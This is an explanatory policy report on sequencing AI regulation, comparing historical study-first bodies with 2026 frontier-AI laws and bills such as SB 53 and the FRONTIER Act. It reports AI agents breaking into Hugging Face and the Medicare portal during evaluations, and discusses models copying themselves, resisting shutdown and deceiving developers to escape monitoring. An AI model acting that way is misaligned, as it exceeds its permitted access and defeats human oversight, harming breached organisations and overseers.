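Massachusetts tried a study-first body in 1869, when it set up a board of three railroad commissioners. The board could inspect railroads, hear complaints and investigate accidents, but in most matters it could only recommend changes. But the law required companies to give the board any information it asked for, according to SNAC's *Massachusetts. Board of Railroad Commissioners*, an archival record of the agency.

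The board did well with these limited powers. Crafts's *State Railroad Commissions*, published by a railway trade paper after the board's first ten years, reports that companies promptly followed almost all of its recommendations on complaints. Crafts credits the board's published reasoning, its freedom from party politics and the legislature's undisputed right to step in if a company refused. The board also found that railroads kept their accounts in ways that made comparison impossible. It asked for a uniform system, and legislators gave it the power to impose one in 1876. The board's powers over fares and services remained weak until 1911.

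The board's safety record is less reassuring. In August 1871, two years after the board began work, an express ran into the back of a stopped train at Revere and killed about 30 people. Charles Francis Adams Jr., the board's leading member, wrote in *Novel Appliances*, a chapter of his 1879 book on railroad accidents, that a modern brake already common elsewhere in the country could have prevented the crash. Only one Massachusetts railroad had adopted it, and some managers insisted even after the crash that their old hand brakes were better. Companies had fitted it to 93 locomotives by 1872 and 313 by 1874, and by 1877 the board described it as generally adopted. In the seven years after Revere, Massachusetts railroads carried about 230 million passengers, two of whom died from causes beyond their own control.

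Adams was judging his own work, but his figures suggest that a body without the power to issue orders can still make an industry safer. He also credited the disaster with more of the improvement than anything else. The board already had the right advice, but it took a serious accident to get companies to follow it. Waiting for an accident is acceptable with brakes, but not with a technology whose first serious accident might be a catastrophe.

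In 1903 the United States created the Bureau of Corporations to investigate large companies and report on them. President Theodore Roosevelt described its method to Congress the next year as "co-operation, not antagonism" (quoted by JD Supra, a legal publisher). According to a centenary history by the FTC (2003), the bureau's 1906 report on transporting petroleum shaped that year's Hepburn Act on railroads. The bureau's work also helped the government prosecute Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court broke up in 1911. The bureau got results within three years partly because prosecutors could use its findings under an existing law against monopolies.

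However, it came too late to affect the mergers that had prompted public concern. In *The Origins of the FTC*, Winerman (2003) describes a merger wave that peaked between 1898 and 1902, with 1,208 firms disappearing in 1899 alone. At least 42 of the combined companies held more than 70% of their industries. A merger that could have been blocked with a single decision takes years of litigation to undo.

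In 1914, 11 years after creating the bureau, Congress passed a law to replace it with the FTC. The House first voted for another investigatory commission, and the bill included the power to issue orders against unfair competition only after President Woodrow Wilson changed his mind. Until 1938, if a company ignored such an order, the agency could only ask a court for an injunction. But the FTC inherited the bureau's staff and investigations, so it did not have to start from scratch.

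The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) work on nanomaterials shows how long a government can take just to make reporting compulsory. Nanomaterials are engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre, at which a chemical can behave differently than it usually does. In January 2008 the EPA asked companies to report voluntarily what they made and what they knew about its safety. By that December, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials. The agency estimated in an interim report that it had received no information on roughly 90% of the nanomaterials probably on the market. Only four companies had agreed to develop new safety data.

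The programme closed at the end of 2009. The agency proposed a compulsory reporting rule in 2015 and completed it in January 2017, nine years after the first invitation. The rule only required companies to report information such as production volumes, uses and existing health data, and did not restrict any material. Officials had known since early 2009 that voluntary reporting had failed. The delay came from turning that knowledge into a rule, and more study would not have shortened it.

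Massachusetts and the Bureau of Corporations could build on existing legal powers, such as the power to require information or to prosecute under a statute. The nanomaterials programme had no such powers behind it, which makes it the closest match to the voluntary testing arrangements for AI in Britain and the United States. However, today's few frontier developers are far easier to identify than the makers of nanomaterials were.

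### Legislative time and AI time

Barnett reports estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The table applies the lowest figure to the time earlier rules took. The results are a rough guide to the scale of the change, since nobody knows whether the rate will hold for a decade.

| From | To | Time | Reduction in computing needed for the same ability, at a factor of 3 a year |
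|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | 1 year | 3 times |
| Bureau of Corporations (1903) | Hepburn Act (1906) | 3 years | 27 times |
| Proposal for the EU's AI Act (April 2021) | Power to fine developers of general-purpose models (August 2026) | 5 years and 3 months | About 320 times |
| Massachusetts railroad board (1869) | Power over accounts (1876) | 7 years | About 2,200 times |
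| First modern seat belt (1959) | US requirement for new cars (1968) | 9 years | About 20,000 times |
| Voluntary nanomaterials programme (2008) | Compulsory reporting (2017) | 9 years | About 20,000 times |

Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on an international scientific report, write that the computing used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued and developers kept using computing more efficiently at the same pace, the largest training runs would become about 12 times as effective each year.

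The models' abilities have also changed quickly. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues listed multi-day programming and research projects among the tasks that models could not do independently. Fifteen months later Lehane credited OpenAI's agents with some research tasks of that length, although he was describing his own company's product. A government that took as long as the EU to move from proposal to enforcement would be regulating very different systems from those it had studied.

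Some rules go out of date much faster than others. At the fastest rate Barnett reports, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall tenfold within seven months, so a fixed threshold for training computing power could lose much of its meaning before a legislature next met. Even at the slowest rate, the computing power needed would fall ninefold between the reviews that the FRONTIER Act schedules every two years. A duty to report a break-in within 72 hours means the same thing however capable the model was. Legislators can therefore pass reporting duties early with little risk that technical progress will make them outdated, as long as the test for which developers must report is easy to change.

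### How governments could lose the option to act

Slow rulemaking does more damage if governments lose the means of enforcing the rules during the delay. In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder, and considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

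Delay could make AI hardware harder to regulate. Officials could still find and monitor most of the world's AI computing power, because it sits in fairly few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. This becomes harder as smugglers and legitimate sellers spread chips more widely. Governments that expected a ban might also hoard chips in military sites, and would then struggle to prove to one another that they were not using them.

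Other changes would weaken any limit on training. Developers are learning to split a training run across distant clusters, each of which could be small enough to escape notice. If better methods eventually allowed someone to train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip, controlling computing power would no longer work. Governments could then restrict research too, but tracking human scientists would achieve little if AI systems did the research. A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be even harder to contain.

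Political changes could also remove the option. Businesses and the public may come to depend on AI and resist any interruption, while developers grow richer and lobby harder. A war between the United States and China would end any chance of mutual inspection. Barnett sees some hope in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

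He warns that governments will not get a clear signal before it is too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act well before they are sure. He says they should trace existing chips, require new ones to confirm their location, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power. He also wants them to fund research on how to monitor chips, make developers report capabilities, incidents and hardware, and consider resident inspectors like those in American nuclear plants.

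Most of these measures increase what governments know without stopping any developer from training a model. Barnett's argument therefore supports setting up a body early to monitor AI, but one that monitors chips and data centres as well as models. The cost may not be as low as he expects for universities and small companies that would have to rent what they now own.

### Early rules can miss their target

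Fast progress is also a reason to doubt early rules. In *Robot Regulations*, an American law review article on generative AI, Perritt recommends waiting to see how the technology develops. If government does regulate, he wants narrow rules based on the probability of particular harms to interests the law already protects, and he wants courts to be able to review what officials do. He also warns against mistaking a general dislike of new technology or of large social networks for a case for regulating AI.

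The EU's AI Act supports his caution. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, such as screening job applicants, and contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators were still debating the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they had to add rules for models with no single use. If the EU had finished the law a year earlier, its detailed rules would have largely missed the most important development in the field.

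Study can also stop a government from adopting a bad rule. When the Massachusetts board began work, many people expected it to recommend a general cut in railroad fares by law. The legislature told it to study the idea, and it concluded that no single rule would be fair, because a reasonable fare for one line could ruin another. The board itself mistakenly urged the state, more than once, to buy a railroad and run it in competition with private companies, but it later dropped the plan, which would have been far harder to abandon after the purchase.

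These examples count against detailed early rules about products and prices, but they give little reason to oppose rules that make developers report what they know. If Massachusetts had waited without the power to demand information, it would have learned much less about fares. Perritt himself wants more openness about how developers train models. His article deals mainly with systems that produce text, images and music. Courts can handle many of the harms from those systems after they happen, but that approach works less well for agents that break into computer systems.

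### Triggers, deadlines and interim limits

Legislators can try to keep the benefits of study without open-ended delay by using triggers. A trigger is a condition written into law that brings a prepared rule into force when a stated event occurs. The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised proposed something similar, a blueprint that would match policy responses to different conditions in society. They objected that nobody could tell when such a blueprint was complete. A useful trigger has to specify what to measure, who will measure it and what happens next.

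Suppose officials can score a dangerous ability, regard 100 as the danger point and expect the best models' scores to double every six months. If they need 18 months to write a rule once a score reaches the trigger, they have to set the trigger at 12.5, because scores will double three times in that period. If legislators have already written the rule and it takes a month to come into force, officials can set the trigger at about 89. A lower trigger will produce more false alarms. A false alarm wastes some money if the rule requires an outside test, but it could hold back a harmless product if the rule is a ban.

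Barnett's warning applies here, because nobody knows where the danger point is and tests can miss an ability. If the true figure might be 50, both triggers have to fall by half. Governments could also use triggers that are easier to verify, such as a confirmed break-in by a developer's agents or the theft of a model's weights, but these act only after some damage has occurred. A company should not set the trigger that would restrain it, as Anthropic's removal of its own pause showed.

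Deadlines address delay more directly, but an agency can miss them. In 2008 Congress gave the US road-safety agency three years to write a rule on what drivers must be able to see behind their cars, and the agency took six. Congress had more success with a 1984 hazardous waste law, which ordered the EPA to set treatment standards by fixed dates and barred companies from putting untreated waste in the ground if the agency missed those dates. The EPA signed the last main set of standards in May 1990, the month of the final deadline.

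The automatic ban changed what industry wanted. A company that dislikes regulation gains from delay if nothing happens after a missed deadline, but if a strict rule takes effect instead, the company has a reason to help the agency finish a more sensible one. A legislature could use this method for AI by, for example, requiring developers to get approval for certain tests after a set date unless a regulator has issued safety standards for those tests. The risk is that officials write a poor rule in a hurry, or that the strict default takes effect and stops useful work.

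Interim limits restrict the most dangerous activity while study continues, which matters most when much of the possible harm could occur before the study ends. Genetic research in the 1970s is an encouraging example. In 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss the risks, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that required stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The agency began to relax the guidelines in 1978, as researchers learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared.

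The biologists had advantages that AI regulators lack. Public money paid for much of the work, so the government could attach conditions to its grants, and no company was close to selling a product. Frontier developers compete for large profits and do most of their work with private money, so a voluntary pause would probably not last. A legislature could instead limit specific experiments, such as evaluations in which agents can reach computers outside the laboratory, and have the limit expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. A body with insight alone could not enforce such a limit, so the legislature would have to give some agency that power before the study began.

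## Which rules have been adopted or proposed, and in what order?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted binding rules for frontier developers, and none of them requires a study to be finished before developers' duties begin. California came closest, because its governor commissioned a report before he signed the law. These laws mostly require developers to provide information, so officials learn about the industry by enforcing them. Bills in the US Congress vary more. One would only have provided for the study of AI, and another would stop advanced AI development until an agency exists.

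| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Strongest power over a developer | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Fines | Commissioned study, then rules that supply information |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Adopted in 2026 | Rules mainly for outside assessors and auditors | Rules first |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Fines | Rules first, with an office that learns from reports |
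| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Compulsory independent audit | Rules first |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Rules first, then a year of learning before enforcement |
| National AI Commission Act (2023) | Lapsed | None | Study only |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Senate bill | Ban on release without government testing | Compulsory study, then plans for permanent rules |
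| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills | Compulsory independent audit | Study and rules together |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | House bill, under revision | Emergency order to halt | Power to halt at once, detailed rules later |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Private draft, under revision | Halt by a federal judge | Rules first |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Bill in both chambers | Pause on advanced development | Halt first, then an agency |

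### The American state laws

SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, review it every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

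The law also creates sources of evidence for later rules. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year, and the state's technology department must advise legislators on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology.

One of those definitions already looks too narrow. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, but it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Unless the agents' behaviour met that second test, California probably had no right to a report on either break-in.

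New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour deadline and also requires an independent audit, which the other two laws do not.

California turned to auditors in 2026, with SB 813 on independent safety assessors and AB 1405 on AI auditors. As first debated in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and avoid conflicts of interest. It makes sense to set standards for auditors early, even before deciding whether to require audits, because a state cannot train a competent profession in the few months between passing an audit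 law and enforcing it.

### The European Union's duties

Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models pose systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold for systemic risk must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

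The code of practice gives the companies that signed it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. No American state law gives officials that power over a frontier model.

The maximum fines also differ. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue reports an incident 30 days late. California could fine it up to $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, while the EU could fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million. The Californian fine would barely affect a company that size, though it might still want to avoid a public lawsuit. By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine developers for only four months and California for 11, too short a time to show how strictly either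 will use its powers.

### Bills that put study first

The clearest study-first proposal in Congress was the National AI Commission Act, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in June 2023 with members of both parties. Democrats and Republicans would each have chosen ten of the 20 commissioners, who would have included computer scientists and people from industry, government and civil society. The commission would have reviewed how the United States regulates AI and recommended any new structures the country needed, but it would have had no power over developers. It would have delivered an interim report after six months, a final report six months later and a follow-up a year after that.

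Congress never passed the bill. If it had done so that summer, the commission would have finished around the end of 2025, before AI agents broke into outside organisations. Its commissioners would have had to predict such incidents from weaker evidence.

The House did study AI by other means. Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led a bipartisan task force that published a long report in December 2024, but they still disagreed about legislation afterward. When Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft law in June 2026, Lieu and the other leaders of a Democratic commission on AI said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

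In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a computing threshold to take part. They would have to submit their models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and a developer that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Within about a year, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on what it had learned. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

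The senators' bill required developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them. Officials would know what a dangerous model could do but could not block its release until Congress acted on their plan. This is close to insight in the strict sense, with a strong penalty for refusing to provide it. The ban applied only to making a model available outside the company, so a developer could still have run a dangerous evaluation on an unreleased model, which is how the Hugging Face break-in began.

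### Study and rules together in the June 2026 draft

Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, appeared two days after President Trump's order on voluntary testing. It would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times what Congress had allowed it in 2024. The centre would evaluate AI systems, monitor progress and write voluntary standards.

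Binding duties on the industry would have applied while the centre was still doing this work. Frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million would have had to report critical safety incidents and undergo an independent audit twice a year, and employees who exposed problems would have had legal protection.

In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office listed California's requirement to publish summaries of training data among the affected laws, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

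Two technology trade associations supported the draft, while the labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen objected to its treatment of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought overriding so much state law made it "net-negative as written".

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, because a single bill might have needed the approval of eight House committees. Saxena reports that 11 bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety duties went into the FRONTIER Act, which does not fund the centre. Congress could now adopt the duties without the study the June draft paired with them.

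### What the FRONTIER Act would do, and when

The Congressional Record (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, when the House referred it to two committees. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the sponsors introduced it in June, but that date probably comes from an earlier draft. In the seven weeks between the draft and the bill, the sponsors narrowed the override of state law. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits, called the new version "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", according to Capitol Releases.

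The text before the US House of Representatives sets a separate deadline for each duty.

| Time | What would happen |
|---|---|
| On enactment | The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders, and developers would have to publish a report with each new model |
| Within 180 days | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules on safety plans and on licensing outside verifiers, and open a channel for incident reports |
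| After one year | Large developers would have to publish safety plans, hire an independent auditor and register with the department |
| One year after the department licenses the first available verifier | Very large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months |

If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027 and the department met every deadline, the licensing rules would be ready by late December 2027. If the first verifier got its licence three months later, the largest developers would have until late March 2029 to hire one, and the first report might arrive that September, more than two years after enactment. By then, at the slowest rate Barnett reports, the computing needed for a given level of ability would have fallen about 12-fold.

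In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan, which it could do even if the plan were weak. A verifier assesses whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough, by the standard that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That standard is vague, and the bill leaves verifiers to decide much of what it means. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own tests and methods, which the Under Secretary would approve or reject. The department would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete. Different verifiers could therefore try different methods, and the government could keep learning after the rules took effect. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter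 careless assessments.

The Under Secretary's office would have many tasks before it knew much about the field. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, says these include reviewing incident reports, licensing verifiers and reconsidering the coverage thresholds. The bill gives the office no funding of its own, and developers' fees would cover only the cost of registering them.

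The bill would require earlier notice of incidents like those of 2026. A developer would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe a critical safety incident had happened, and a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before the company emailed Services Australia. That assumes the breach was a "loss of control", a term the bill does not define. The report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and the bill would not require a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into.

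### Who could halt a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would have several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
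3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for up to 90 days. Renewing it requires new findings based on the facts at that time.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

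Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover later models trained substantially on the halted model's outputs, so a developer could not use distillation to avoid it.

The department would also face a tight timetable. If a developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. The Secretary could not then issue another provisional order on the same facts.

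Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts reports that outside evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent danger to it within 72 hours. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have the same deadline, but they would need a licence, which the department could refuse or revoke.

Both proposals would stop other agencies from halting a model because of such dangers, which would limit improvised interventions like the one Anthropic faced in June 2026. They differ in who has to act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might have to stop for several weeks before an ordinary court could review the order, so an ignorant or vindictive official could do serious damage. Anthropic's version protects developers better against that. Federal judges can act within hours in an emergency, but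 they have no technical staff, and a judge who doubted the evidence could leave a dangerous model running.

Lieu, who had wanted a study in 2023, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day that the FRONTIER Act was introduced. According to Crowell & Moring, his bill would require certain companies to keep the technical means of shutting down their systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. The two bills could complement each other, because the FRONTIER Act would allow action before harm occurs but would not require developers to build an off switch.

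### A pause until an agency exists

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would reverse the usual order by pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, and it would prohibit the release of superintelligence. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting one criterion is enough, several 2026 models might already qualify.

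The pause's main advantage over studying first is that it would prevent most new harm while officials set up the agency. It would have the same drawbacks as any other national limit on speed. Companies would have a strong reason to help Congress create the agency quickly, much as the 1984 ban on untreated hazardous waste gave industry a reason to want treatment standards. People who wanted a permanent halt would have a reason to prolong the pause, and could do so by opposing every proposed agency.

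Another Democrat, Representative Ro Khanna, intends to propose a ban on models that can improve themselves, lasting until federal safeguards are in place, according to Crowell & Moring. Irreplaceable, a campaign group that wants all frontier AI development to stop, argues that a halt would give Congress time to write a good law, CityNews reports.

### The incoming Congress

The FRONTIER Act will lapse with all other unpassed bills when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits of AI systems that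 help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Their main known difference is over state laws, on which the sponsors' text has taken three forms. The June draft covered every state law on how developers build AI models, but for only three years. The July bill was narrower, covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, but it had no end date. Although it barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations", the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Under the outline that Trahan released on 19 November, a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one.

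That last version does not specify who would compare the laws. Illinois requires an audit of each large developer, while the FRONTIER Act also requires a licensed verifier for the very largest. A court could find the state law weaker overall or stronger on one point, and developers might have to follow both until the court ruled. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of November that Trahan had not yet released the full text.

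The Democrats will need Republican votes to pass any of this. They have 56 senators, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. An Under Secretary with the power to write rules for frontier developers may also conflict with his administration's opposition to a new rulemaking agency, although the administration has since backed an accord that leaves room for legislation.

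Members also disagree about which committee should do the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI when he challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership. Schumer, who won on 1 December, had not said whether he supported the idea. By 4 December senators had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee, CityNews reports.

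A single committee could spare sponsors from splitting a bill among eight committees, as Obernolte and Trahan had to do, but setting one up would take time and might become a reason to postpone legislation. As a smaller step, more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and help write bills. The caucus cannot compel companies to answer questions, so it will depend on members' contacts in industry and government for information.
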